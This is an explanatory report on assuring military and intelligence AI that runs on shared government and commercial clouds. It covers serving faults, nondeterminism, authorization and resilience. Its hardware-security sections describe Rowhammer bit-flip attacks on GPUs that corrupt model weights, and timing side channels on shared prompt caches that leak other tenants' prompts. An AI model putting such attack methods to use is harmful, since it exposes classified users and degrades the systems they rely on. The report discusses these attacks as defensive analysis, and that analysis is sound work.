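# Assurance of Military and Intelligence AI on Shared Government Compute

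## What shared government compute is and what assurance has to show

Shared government compute is computing capacity reserved for government work and shared by several agencies, military units or programs, whoever owns or runs the machines. Defence and intelligence agencies increasingly run machine-learning models on it. They use department-wide portals, the supercomputers of national laboratories, and clouds that companies such as Amazon have built for classified information. Sharing spares each agency the cost of its own data center and gives many of them access to the same scarce chips and the same models. It also separates the people who rely on a model from those who control the machines it runs on. Assurance is the evidence, gathered before and during use, that a system meets stated requirements. On a shared platform, that evidence has to come from several organizations. The United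 States has published more on the subject than any other country, so most known cases are American.

### The path of a request

Suppose an analyst on a classified network has forty new reports about naval movements in the Persian Gulf and asks a model to summarize them and point out where they conflict. Intelligence agencies want this kind of help. Michael Ellis, deputy director of the CIA, said in April 2026 that the agency would put AI "coworkers" inside its analysts' software to help draft key judgments and compare drafts against the agency's standards, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). He also said the CIA first used AI to generate an intelligence report in 2025.

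The request first reaches an application run by the analyst's agency or a program within it. That agency or program is a tenant, meaning it runs its own systems on a platform it shares with others. The tenant chooses the model, decides what the application may do, and writes the standing instructions sent with every request, such as an instruction to give a source for each statement. The tenant is responsible if those instructions are poor.

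The application then confirms who the analyst is and looks up which documents this person may read. A security clearance alone is not enough, because agencies also restrict each secret to people who need it for their work. The tenant and whoever owns the documents set these permissions together, and the tenant enforces them using login and access tools that the operator provides. The operator runs the machines and their basic software, and may be an agency, a laboratory or a cloud company.

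The application fetches the reports only at this point. Engineers call the method retrieval-augmented generation, and *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) describes how contractors build it for secret material. They convert an agency's files into clean text and store it in a vector database, which indexes passages by meaning as well as by keyword. The software finds the passages closest to the request and adds them to the text sent to the model. The model processes the reports for that one request, and its weights, the numbers set during training, do not change.

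The alternative would be to train the model on the agency's files. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst whose company prepares such files for retrieval, told German that "compartmentalization goes out the window" with this approach, because someone who works on Iraq could ask for the real names of agents in Asia. Retrieval prevents this only as long as the permissions are right. If the tenant has filed a report in the wrong library, the model will summarize it for people who shouldn't see it.

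The question and passages go together to the serving software, which loads the model's weights, queues requests from many users and passes them to the accelerator chips. These chips, usually graphics processors, do the arithmetic and produce the answer a word or part of a word at a time. The operator is normally responsible for both the serving software and the chips. The supplier, the company or body that made the model, is responsible for the weights and for its own statements about them, but it may never see the model in use. For example, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, offers other companies' models through a service named Bedrock. According to AWS's *Data protection*, the supplier delivers its software and AWS copies it into accounts that the supplier cannot enter, so the supplier sees neither the customers' prompts nor the logs. AWS protects the infrastructure, and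 customers are responsible for their own content and security settings.

Contracts can divide the work differently. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a classified deployment in which OpenAI keeps running its own safety filters and its security-cleared engineers help the government. An operator may also see more of the traffic than its customers expect. For three recent Anthropic models (Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2), AWS keeps prompts and answers for up to 30 days and its staff may review them, because Anthropic makes human review a condition of access. AWS's *Data retention* adds that some customers can obtain an exemption. Both AWS documents cover the commercial service, not the classified regions, whose terms may differ.

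Filters may screen the answer before the application displays it, ideally with links to the reports behind each statement. German notes that secure systems often delete questions and answers at the end of a session so that no secrets remain. Deletion also leaves little for a later inquiry to examine if the summary turns out to have misled someone. The tenant has to decide how much to log and who may read the logs.

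Finally, the user, an analyst, checks the summary against the reports and decides whether to pass it on. Ellis insisted on this division of labour, saying the CIA's tool "won't do the thinking for our analysts".

The served system is everything between the analyst's question and the answer on the screen: weights, serving software, hardware, settings, connected data and filters. A change to any of these can change the answer, even if the weights stay the same.

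### Classification levels and separated networks

The two levels of classified information that matter most here are Secret and, above it, Top Secret. Agencies further divide the most sensitive intelligence into compartments, each with its own list of permitted readers. The Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since 2025) grades cloud platforms by "Impact Level". Impact Level 6 is for storing and processing information up to Secret, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026). Impact Level 7 is a looser, semi-official label for the most highly classified systems, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026).

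Classified networks are separate from the public internet and from networks at other classification levels. The Army's chatbot CamoGPT can process classified information on SIPRNet, the military's Secret-level network, but cannot reach the web, according to SOAA's *Despite Early Missteps, GenAI.mil Could Be a Force Multiplier*. A commercial model on such a network is a separate copy. When the supplier fixes a fault in the public version, the classified copy keeps the fault until someone transfers the new version. Test results for the public version are therefore weak evidence about the classified one unless someone has confirmed that the two match.

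An agreement to deploy AI on a classified network establishes permission and intent, but it is not evidence that a given model is already running there. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, published in May 2026, covers agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, AWS and Oracle to deploy their AI at Impact Levels 6 and 7. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the eight companies were still finalizing the details, and the department did not say when the models would be available.

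### Who owns the machines

In the simplest arrangement, the government owns and runs the computers itself. The supercomputers of the national laboratories are the best-documented case. Commercial companies play a much larger part in the other two arrangements.

One kind of shared government compute is the commercial cloud built for classified work. According to Washington Technology's *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry's classified workloads* (2026), Amazon Web Services (AWS) won a $600 million contract in 2013 to supply cloud services to the intelligence agencies through the CIA, and in 2017 it opened its first Secret region, a group of data centers for Secret information. AWS lists intelligence agencies, the Pentagon, civilian agencies and defence contractors among the intended users of its Secret cloud, so all of them would share one operator.

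On June 30, 2026, the company extended this cloud with AWS Secret Cloud for Industry, a service for classified work that contractors own and previously had to run on computers at their own sites. Amazon promises a new classified environment in days instead of months, and the arms maker Northrop Grumman was the first to use the service. Responsibility is divided in a way that is typical of the whole arrangement. AWS manages the infrastructure. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs much of the Pentagon's computing, has provisionally authorized the service at Impact Level 6. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which oversees contractors' handling of secrets, must approve each contractor's own system before the contractor connects over a private line from its existing secure site.

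Government bodies rent in the same way. Also on June 30, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the US nuclear arsenal, announced a cloud set up with AWS for Secret/Restricted Data, which covers secret information about nuclear weapons. NNSA (2026) describes it as the first cloud authorized to process such data across the whole enterprise. The agency intends it to connect the laboratories, plants and sites that design and build the weapons. Washington Technology reports that AWS plans to spend up to $50 billion on AI and supercomputing for government customers and aims for 1.3 gigawatts of capacity across its unclassified, Secret and Top Secret regions.

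Commercial equipment can also go inside a government-accredited site belonging to an agency or a contractor, often a Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility (SCIF). *Mobile SCIF Network Will Expand Classified Opportunities for Cleared Contractors* (Burkhart, McCarthy et al., 2026) defines SCIFs as accredited spaces that meet the government's requirements for protecting classified information from unauthorized access. Because SCIFs are in short supply, the Pentagon announced a plan in September 2026 to deploy about 50 mobile ones.

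CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips to leading AI laboratories, and the defence contractor Leidos announced a venture of this kind on July 30, 2026. CoreWeave is to install its cloud platform in SCIF-accredited data centers, including its networking, storage and software for training and running models. *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026) describes Leidos's role as the work a commercial cloud company cannot readily do: accreditation, secure architecture, cyber operations and fitting the platform to the agencies' work. All of this was still a plan in July. In the joint statement (CoreWeave, 2026), CoreWeave "plans to offer" the platform, the features are "envisioned", and deployment depends on federal appropriations. The companies named no site, customer or opening date.

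Much "government" compute, then, is privately owned, privately operated, or both. A data center's location on a military base does not show that the government owns or runs it. The Army has chosen the investment firm Carlyle to build a data center at Fort Bliss in Texas and the data-center company CyrusOne to build another at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, on 50-year leases, according to Bloomberg Government's *Army Taps Private Capital to Build Data Centers on Its Bases* (2026). Several companies may also split the private roles. According to German, Anthropic's Claude reached the Pentagon's classified networks through a 2024 deal in which AWS provided the cloud and the software company Palantir provided the platform on top of it.

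Vinh Nguyen, the first chief responsible AI officer of the National Security Agency (the US signals-intelligence agency), begins his half of *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, a commentary written with Horowitz, with the sentence "The national security enterprise runs on AI infrastructure it does not own." An agency can inspect machines it owns, but when it rents them, it has to get the evidence for assurance from the operator and the supplier, through contracts, audits and its own tests.

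### Reliability, robustness, steerability and controllability

In June 2026 President Trump ordered national security agencies to assure that the AI they adopt has four qualities. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) defines each of them.

Reliability is the ability of a system "to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions". For the analyst, this means that the system consistently produces complete summaries of ordinary reports, with nothing made up.

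Robustness is the ability "to maintain a level of performance under a variety of circumstances", and the White House includes circumstances "outside intended operating conditions". A robust summarizer maintains its performance even when reports arrive as bad scans or rough translations, or when an adversary has planted false text in them.

Steerability is the ability "to shape the internal behavior of a system" so that it pursues "a given set of objectives". For example, a satellite navigator set to avoid toll roads will avoid them on every route it plans. An agency might likewise want a model that always reports disagreement between sources.

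Controllability is the ability "to monitor the operation and outcomes of a system" and to "take corrective action as needed". For example, an operator has it if they can notice that a new version has begun to drop the word "not" from summaries and can restore the old version.

A system can have one of these qualities and lack another. A model may follow its objectives on clean text but fail on a bad scan, or perform well for months on a platform where nobody could stop it if it went wrong. Nguyen calls the standard precise, and its wording is clear enough, but it contains no numbers. The phrases "as required", "given conditions" and "a level of performance" leave the threshold to whoever writes the requirement for a particular use. The acceptable rate of missed reports is much lower for a system that warns of attack than for one that compiles a morning digest. Nguyen also concedes that a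 standard is only as good as the means of verifying it.

### Four questions for every case

The path of the analyst's request raises four questions that apply to any model on shared government compute: whether the served system performs, whether the platform is secure and available, whether the data is properly governed, and who is responsible for the output. Good evidence on one question can leave the others unanswered.

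Test and evaluation, which official texts often expand to "test, evaluation, verification and validation", measures and judges a system's performance. A useful test of the analyst's tool would run reports like those the agency receives through the complete served system, and have experienced analysts mark what the summaries left out or made up. The testers would have to repeat it after any significant change to the model, the settings or the document library. A supplier's published benchmark score covers only a small part of this, because it measures the weights alone under the supplier's own conditions.

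Security evidence is mostly an authorization to operate, an official's written acceptance of the security risk of running a system. Tenants build on the operator's authorization through inherited controls, which are security measures they count as met because the platform provides them. An authorization does not show whether a model's summaries are accurate. Availability depends partly on power, spare chips and network links, and partly on who can switch the model off. The White House wants agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable a system that missions depend on.

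Data can be mishandled even on a perfectly secure platform, as when someone misfiles a report while every machine works as designed. Governance covers who may read each document, whether the operator keeps the prompts, whether anyone trains a model on them, and whether the agency had the legal right to hold the information. That legal right matters most when the records concern citizens of the agency's own country.

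The White House holds commanders, directors and heads of agencies accountable for lawful use at every level of command. Suppose a commander reads in the summary that a ship has left port, when the report stated that it had not. The cause might be the analyst's wording, the tenant's retrieval, a setting the operator changed overnight or a weakness in the supplier's weights. The analyst can see only the first of these. The officer accountable for the error needs records from all four parties and the authority to take the model out of use until somebody finds the cause.

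The public evidence on these questions is uneven. The Pentagon requires Amazon's Secret cloud to have authorization at Impact Level 6, and the Defense Information Systems Agency is known to have granted provisional authorization to the new industry service. Neither the security assessments behind that decision nor any results from testing models on the classified side are public.

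## How shared hardware and serving software can change or leak a model's output

The best public evidence of how serving hardware and software can spoil or leak a model's answers comes from university laboratories and from companies that run commercial AI services or very large computing clusters. No comparable account of a classified AI service is public. The civilian cases are still relevant to government platforms because the 2026 agreements bring commercial models, chips and clouds onto classified networks.

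### Three faults in one commercial service

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain that the answers had gotten worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, attributes the decline entirely to three faults in the serving infrastructure. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chips (Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs and NVIDIA's graphics processors, or GPUs) and aims for the same quality on all of them.

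The first fault was in routing. From August 5, some requests for the model Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for forthcoming support for much longer inputs. This initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic balanced traffic between servers raised the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. About 30% of users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users repeatedly got poor answers while others noticed nothing.

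The misrouting rate was different for customers who used Sonnet 4 through other companies' clouds. It peaked at 0.18% of requests on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's cloud. A customer who tested one platform would have learned very little about the others. Anthropic had finished the repair on its own service and on Google's by September 16, but the repair was still in progress on Bedrock when it published its account.

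The second fault began on August 25 with a wrong setting on the TPU servers. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens (words or parts of words) that did not belong in the answer. As a result, some English replies contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. Two models produced such output for about three days and Sonnet 4 for about eight. Anthropic did not report what share of requests this fault affected. The other companies' clouds were not affected.

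The third fault affected how the serving software chose each token, which it does by ranking the candidates and discarding the unlikely ones. Because a large model is spread over many chips, Anthropic used a fast approximate method to find the top of the ranking. Some steps ran at 16-bit precision and others at 32-bit, so they could rank different tokens first, and the best candidate sometimes vanished. Engineers had patched this symptom in December 2024. In August 2025 they corrected the precision problem and removed the patch, which had been hiding a separate bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip. The approximate method now sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and certain numbers of requests processed together. Unrelated changes, such as switching on debugging tools, could make the bug appear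 or disappear. Anthropic confirmed the bug in one model, suspected it in two more, and again did not publish the share of requests affected. It then switched to exact ranking, which was slightly less efficient.

Anthropic ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and it released changes to small groups of users first. These checks missed all three faults, partly because a model can often make an isolated mistake and still reach the right answer, so the degradation was hard to distinguish from ordinary noise in the scores. Each fault also produced different symptoms on different platforms, so users' complaints did not suggest a single cause. Privacy controls kept engineers from reading most of the affected conversations.

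A classified network would make that last obstacle worse. The supplier's engineers may have no access, and users cannot post examples of bad output online, as many Claude users did. Cleared engineers, like those OpenAI has promised the Pentagon, would partly solve this problem. An authorization to operate does not address it, because none of the three faults was a security breach.

### Why the same prompt can give different answers

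Answers can also vary when nothing is broken. Users expect some variation, since models normally pick each token partly at random. Setting the "temperature" to zero removes this randomness by making the software always pick the most likely token. Even then, the same prompt often gives different answers in practice.

This happens because computers round as they add, so the order of addition can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1000 and 4 first, it gets 1004, which it rounds to 1000, and adding the other 4 gives 1000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1000 + 8 rounds to 1010. Chips keep more digits than this, but the order can still affect their results, and a model's answer depends on billions of additions.

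Serving software groups requests from many users into a batch, and the size of the batch rises and falls with traffic. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, argues that the variation comes mainly from these changes in batch size. The fastest way to divide up a sum depends on the batch size, so the order of addition changes with it. The amount of work other people send can therefore alter an answer, although no text passes from one user to another. Many engineers have instead blamed the thousands of parallel units in a GPU, which can finish their work in any order, but the routines that a language model normally uses give bit-for-bit identical results when the same set of requests runs again.

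The company's researchers measured the effect with Qwen3-235B, a large open model. They sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". Both are correct, and the experiment counted differences rather than errors.

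Rounding can affect correctness too. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the batch size, the number of GPUs or the GPU version can significantly change a model's responses. The problem is greatest in reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps. A tiny difference near the start can lead to a different chain and sometimes a different conclusion. A benchmark score therefore depends partly on the hardware used to measure it.

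Thinking Machines Lab's remedy was a set of routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these in place, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the routines are slower. In a separate trial with a smaller model on one GPU, standard software produced 1,000 short answers in 26 seconds, while the first repeatable version took 55 seconds and an improved one took 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how developers then built the approach into SGLang, a widely used serving program, so operators need not write the routines themselves. Repeatable answers can still be wrong, and they are guaranteed to be identical only on the same hardware and software versions.

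Repeatability is useful to an agency mainly for finding out what went wrong. If a summary misleads a commander, an investigator who reruns the prompt on an ordinary service may get a correct summary and conclude that the user misread the original. Unless the platform runs in a repeatable mode, only a stored copy of the original answer is dependable evidence.

### Other tenants on the same machine

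Sharing a chip also makes deliberate interference possible. Computer memory stores each bit as a small electric charge, and accessing one row of cells very rapidly can disturb neighboring rows enough to flip a bit. Engineers have known about this effect, called Rowhammer, in ordinary computer memory for over a decade. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) was the first paper to show it on a separate graphics card, the NVIDIA A6000, a workstation model that cloud companies also rent out.

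The three Toronto researchers found only eight bits that they could flip in the part of the memory they examined. They tried four of the flips on five image-recognition models. Two had almost no effect. The other two changed the part of a stored weight that sets its order of magnitude, and in the worst of 50 attempts, one such flip cut the best model's accuracy from about 80% to under 0.1%. The team tested no language models. The attack assumed that attacker and victim took turns on one GPU and that error correction, which stores extra bits so that the memory can repair a single flip, was off. Error correction is off by default on the card. It slowed machine-learning work by 3% to 10% in the team's tests and uses about 6.5% of the memory.

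A second attack from the same laboratory defeated error correction, which NVIDIA had recommended and which looked like a sufficient defence in 2025. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) flipped between 72,000 and 377,000 bits per gigabyte on four workstation GPUs, compared with 16 for the earlier attack. With so many flips, two or three sometimes fall within the same protected block, which is more than the code can repair. On an A6000 with error correction on, the team crashed the card about once an hour on average and also gained full control of the host computer.

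*GPUHammer* found no bit flips on the cards it tested with high-bandwidth memory, the kind in the data-center chips that serve most large models. A workstation card running a small model in a secure room may therefore be more exposed than a large classified cloud, although one failed method of attack does not prove that the data-center chips are immune. Stronger error-correction codes and memory that tracks heavily used rows would both help. Administrators can also watch the card's error counters, but these miss the flips that error correction fails to detect. Separation is the more dependable defence against other tenants. As the paper explains, giving each tenant a whole GPU, or a partition with its own memory channels, keeps an attacker's data out of the memory banks that hold the victim's.

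Tenants can also learn about one another's prompts from response times, without access to each other's data. Many prompts start with the same text, such as an application's standing instructions, so serving software stores the intermediate results for that text and reuses them. A prompt whose beginning is already in this cache gets a faster response. If several users share one cache, a user can tell from the delay whether somebody else has recently sent a prompt with the same beginning, and a patient attacker can use this to check guesses about what others have written. *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024) described this leak early on and reported shared caches at several popular services.

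*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025) describes how to tell from response times whether a commercial service shares its cache across one user's requests, within an organization or among all customers. *Where the Savings Go* (2026) reports that commercial services now confine each cache to one organization, workspace or account. How much a shared cache leaks depends on the platform. According to *CacheSolidarity* (2026), whether anyone can exploit the leak depends on the length of the shared text, the size of the model, the load and the hardware.

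Confining the cache to an account protects one company from another, but it does much less for an agency. *Where the Savings Go* points out that teams or users within one account may also need isolation from each other, as people who handle secrets normally do. If a department held one account for thousands of analysts, a cleared employee could learn from a shared cache what someone in a closed compartment had been asking about, even if the document permissions worked perfectly. How any classified platform divides its cache is not public.

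The simplest defence is a separate cache for each user or compartment. *Mirage* (2026) notes that this removes the timing leak between users, but the server can no longer reuse its work on text they have in common. It proposes keeping the cache shared and disguising response times once the system detects a pattern of probing. This preserves the reuse but depends on the detector recognising the probing. *Where the Savings Go* examines another weakness of disguising response times. When the server skips work, the queue also gets shorter, and other tenants may be able to notice this from the timing of their own requests. Separate caches seem the better choice for secret material, if only because an inspector can check the separation by reading the configuration.

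### Chips that miscalculate without warning

Even without an attacker, a chip can produce a wrong result and raise no alarm, a problem called silent data corruption. Meta (2025) puts the rate at about one fault per thousand devices. Engineers had reduced an older kind of error, random bit flips, to about one per million, but denser chips introduced new defects. Meta warns that in a service that answers users, one faulty device can affect thousands of people, and corrupted values can bypass rules meant to protect privacy or integrity.

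The newest detailed figures on model training come from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. In *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran a detector during 35 million GPU-hours of training. It found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs and slowed training by 0.86%. Only three of the incidents caused a visible failure, and the other 15 would have gone unnoticed without the detector.

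That comes to one incident in about 1.9 million GPU-hours. Meta's figures give a similar rate. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a Meta training run on 16,000 GPUs in which hardware failed every 2.78 hours. Silent corruption caused about 1.4% of those failures, or one incident in about 3.2 million GPU-hours. At these rates, a government cluster of 1,000 GPUs running all year would have between three and five incidents. This estimate is rough at best, because serving puts a different load on chips from training and both companies could count only the errors they caught.

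Testing chips on delivery misses many faults. Zheng and colleagues studied 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters and found that the usual synthetic tests missed more than 60% of them. Only a quarter of the faults showed up before deployment, while 40% appeared after about a year of use. Lei and colleagues found that the vendor's own diagnostic tests, which take hours, caught only two of eight faulty machines. Those eight had already passed one round of screening, so the tests probably do better on a fresh delivery, and an earlier study put their success rate at about 70%. Faulty chips are hard to detect partly because they usually compute correctly. On one defective GPU, the team ran the same small training job 50 times, and it went wrong once.

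Zheng and colleagues rule out memory as a source of the silent errors they saw, because error correction protects it. But Lei and colleagues traced one of their silent errors to a single flipped bit in a GPU's memory that error correction had failed to flag, so an operator cannot safely assume that the protection always works.

Frequent testing throughout a chip's life helps. In the ByteDance deployment, 13 of the 18 incidents fell in the first half of the period and 5 in the second, as engineers removed the bad GPUs. Meta tests its whole fleet during maintenance every 45 to 60 days. It also runs very short tests alongside normal work, and these cover the fleet within days. New types of chip need particular care. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) lists silent corruption among the new problems that Meta's engineers had to resolve on the AMD GPUs they added to a fleet that had used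 only NVIDIA's. The rate of failed training runs has since fallen to less than half its peak.

### When every tool fails together

A platform can also stop altogether. A cluster that is available 99.5% of the time is down for about 44 hours a year. If twenty programs run their tools on it, all twenty stop during the same hours, and a unit that planned to use one of these tools as a backup for another has neither.

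The real figure may be worse, because a request passes through several services in turn. If the login system, the document store and the network link are also each available 99.5% of the time, and fail independently, all four services are available at once only 0.995⁴, or about 98%, of the time. The analyst is then without the tool for about 174 hours a year, or just over a week.

Adding a second cluster of the same quality greatly reduces downtime if the two fail independently and either can carry the whole load. Both would then be down at once for 0.005 × 0.005 of the year, or 0.0025%, which is about 13 minutes. That figure depends almost entirely on the failures being independent. If 5% of each cluster's downtime comes from a cause that stops both at once, such as a common login system or a faulty software update sent to both, those shared failures alone take more than two hours a year,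 ten times the 13 minutes.

Iranian drones tested this kind of independence on March 1, 2026, when they hit commercial data centers that AWS runs in the Gulf, following US and Israeli strikes on Iran. AWS said that drones had "directly struck" two centers in the United Arab Emirates and that another, landing nearby, had damaged a third in Bahrain, according to Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026). The strikes damaged buildings and cut power. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that all three centers went offline, with outages in banking and payments. Amazon expected a "prolonged" recovery because of the physical damage, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026).

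Cloud companies divide a region into "availability zones", separate sites meant to keep a failure at one from spreading to the others. 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai* describes outages in two zones of the same Emirati region, with around 60 services down. A customer that had spread its systems over those two zones could have lost both. Even a backup in another country, Bahrain, would have been at risk from the same attack. Arab News' *Amazon’s cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks* (2026) reports that on March 24 AWS confirmed a further disruption in Bahrain after drone attacks and said it was helping customers move to servers elsewhere in the world.

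These were commercial sites, and the known victims of the attacks were civilian. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* notes that the US military uses AWS to run the unclassified version of Claude, and that the military did not disclose whether the attacks affected its operations.

### Checks on the running platform

An agency's first precaution is to repeat its tests on the platform that will serve its users, with the same chips, settings and level of traffic. Traffic affects batch size, and Anthropic's compiler bug appeared only at certain batch sizes, which a trial with only a few testers might never produce. New chips, serving software or routing rules are reasons to test again.

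Between full tests, the tenant can send a fixed set of prompts with known good answers around the clock. After its three faults, Anthropic similarly decided to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. The number of prompts needed depends on how rare a fault the agency wants to catch. If a fault spoils a share *p* of requests at random, the chance that *n* prompts all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of hitting Anthropic's routing fault, a tester would have needed 18 prompts during the fault's worst hour, 373 at its initial rate of 0.8%, and more than 1,600 at its peak rate on Bedrock. These are minimums, since many misrouted requests still got acceptable answers. Each prompt should also open a new session, because follow-up messages tend to return to the same server.

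To find faulty chips, the operator should send test calculations to every machine in turn, because one bad GPU among a thousand would receive few of the tenant's prompts. A repeatable serving mode makes both kinds of check much more sensitive, because any difference from the stored answer then shows that something has changed. The mode has to be on for ordinary users too, because otherwise the tests would use different arithmetic from what analysts rely on.

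When a check fails, finding out what changed requires a dated record of the weights, serving software, compiler, chip type, settings and routing rules. This record is separate from those that trace one output to its sources. In August 2025 Anthropic knew that complaints were rising but had no clear way to connect them to its recent changes. On a shared platform the operator makes many of these changes, so the tenant's contract should require the operator to report them, ideally before they take effect.

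Sensitive tenants need their own prompt caches and their own GPUs, or at least their own memory partitions. This separation gives up part of the savings from sharing, so an agency might reserve it for compartments where even the subject of a question is secret.

Finally, the agency needs a fallback site far enough away that one attack, power failure or bad update is unlikely to stop both sites. The model and the document library must already be there, because moving them onto a classified network during an emergency could take too long. Using different chips at the second site lowers the chance that both sites share a defect. But the same model on different chips is a different served system, so the agency has to test it separately before anyone relies on it.

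## Authorizing the shared cloud, and the foreign engineers who maintained it

Before a Pentagon system may handle real data, a senior "authorizing official" must accept the remaining security risk by signing its authorization to operate. On a shared cloud, the operator supplies much of the evidence for this decision, and the official may never see the machines or meet the people who maintain them. In July 2025 it emerged that some of the people maintaining Microsoft's cloud for the Pentagon were in China.

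### Six steps to an authorization

Suppose a naval logistics command wants an AI assistant that searches its repair manuals and supply records to answer mechanics' questions. The traditional procedure for authorizing such a system is the Risk Management Framework, which the Pentagon adopted from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards body.

The command first categorizes the system by rating the potential harm from a leak, from corrupted data and from an outage, each as low, moderate or high. A leak might show an adversary which ships cannot sail, so the command could rate that harm moderate. It could rate the harm from an outage low, because mechanics could still look things up in the manuals.

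These ratings determine a standard list of controls, drawn from NIST's catalogue of more than a thousand. A control is a single safeguard, such as locking an account after repeated failed logins. In this second step, selection, the command adds controls its situation calls for and drops those that do not apply, giving its reasons. Engineers then implement the controls, and the command describes each one in a system security plan.

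Next, assessors who did not build the system check the controls. They read documents, interview staff, run tests and list the weaknesses they find. The authorizing official reviews the security plan, the assessors' report and a schedule for fixing the weaknesses. The official can authorize the system, authorize it with conditions, allow it to run only for testing, or refuse. An ordinary authorization lasts up to three years.

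The last step, monitoring, continues for as long as the system runs. The command looks for new vulnerabilities and reports changes, and a significant change can lead to a new assessment. It is hard to say which changes to an AI system are significant. Anthropic's 2025 faults came from changes to traffic routing and to the method for choosing tokens, which would probably have looked routine to a security office.

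### Impact levels and provisional authorization

The command can rent a platform instead of building a data center. The *Department of Defense Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide* (2017), from the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), sorts cloud services into four impact levels according to the information they may hold. DISA has since revised the guide, but the Pentagon still uses the levels.

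| Impact Level | Information the service may hold |
|---|---|
| 2 | Public information, and other unclassified information that needs little protection |
| 4 | Controlled unclassified information, such as many personnel records |
| 5 | More sensitive controlled information, and unclassified national security systems |
| 6 | Classified information up to Secret |

National security systems are the government information systems that serve intelligence, cryptology, military command or weapons, and they have their own security rules.

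A company that wants to sell a cloud service to the Pentagon usually starts with FedRAMP, the government-wide program for checking the security of commercial clouds. DISA then checks whether the service meets additional military requirements and, if it does, grants a provisional authorization for a particular impact level. The Pentagon may generally award cloud contracts only to providers that have one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DOD's JEDI Cloud Program*. The authorization is provisional because it clears the platform for tenants to build on but doesn't permit any tenant to run a system there, so the logistics command still needs its own authorization to operate.

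Its authorizing official does not have to repeat DISA's work. Under a principle called reciprocity, agencies accept one another's security assessments where they can. If the Army later wanted the same assistant, it could reuse the Navy's test reports and examine only what differed, such as its own documents and users. An Army official would still have to decide whether to accept the risk.

### What the assistant inherits

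The command's security plan has to show who provides each control. The platform's operator provides all physical security, including hiring the guards, locking the server rooms and destroying old disks. The command marks these controls as inherited and cites the provisional authorization as evidence. Its staff will probably never visit the site.

The operator and the command share account management. The operator provides the login service and records each login, while the command decides who gets an account and closes the accounts of people who leave. If a mechanic transfers to another unit and nobody closes the account, the control has failed even though the operator's software works correctly. The plan therefore has to state where the operator's responsibility ends, or each side may assume the other is doing the job.

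The tenant is responsible for document permissions. If the command's engineers put every manual into one search index and check permissions only when a user clicks on a source, the assistant could quote a restricted manual to someone who cannot open it. The operator's authorization would not reveal this mistake. The command can find it by logging in as a user without access to a restricted file and asking about something that appears only in that file.

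No ordinary security control covers the accuracy of the answers. The "integrity" controls in NIST's catalogue detect unauthorized changes to software and data. If the manual gives a tightening torque of 54 newton-metres and the assistant answers 45, the mechanic damages the bolt even though no one has altered the manual or the software. The command needs a separate test with questions whose answers it knows. If the assistant answered 300 representative questions without a mistake, the command could be about 95% confident that the true error rate was below 1%. The authorizing official could lawfully sign the authorization without seeing the results of any such test.

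### The rules since 2025

In September 2025 the Department of War announced the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct to replace its old risk management framework, which it called "overly reliant on static checklists and manual processes" (Breaking Defense, *DoD issues replacement for risk management framework*, 2025). The construct has five phases that follow a system's life: design, build, test, onboard and operations. Automated monitoring starts when the system is deployed, and officials watch its security on live dashboards.

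One of the construct's ten principles is continuous authorization. An ordinary authorization rests on a single assessment, which may be nearly three years old when the authorization expires. A continuous authorization stays valid as long as monitoring shows that the risk remains acceptable. This suits AI services, whose software changes often, provided the monitoring covers the right things.

The ten principles also include inheritance and reciprocity, so the Pentagon intends tenants to rely on shared evidence more than before. In the defence act for 2026, Congress set mandatory deadlines for authorizing officials who review cloud-hosted systems, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*.

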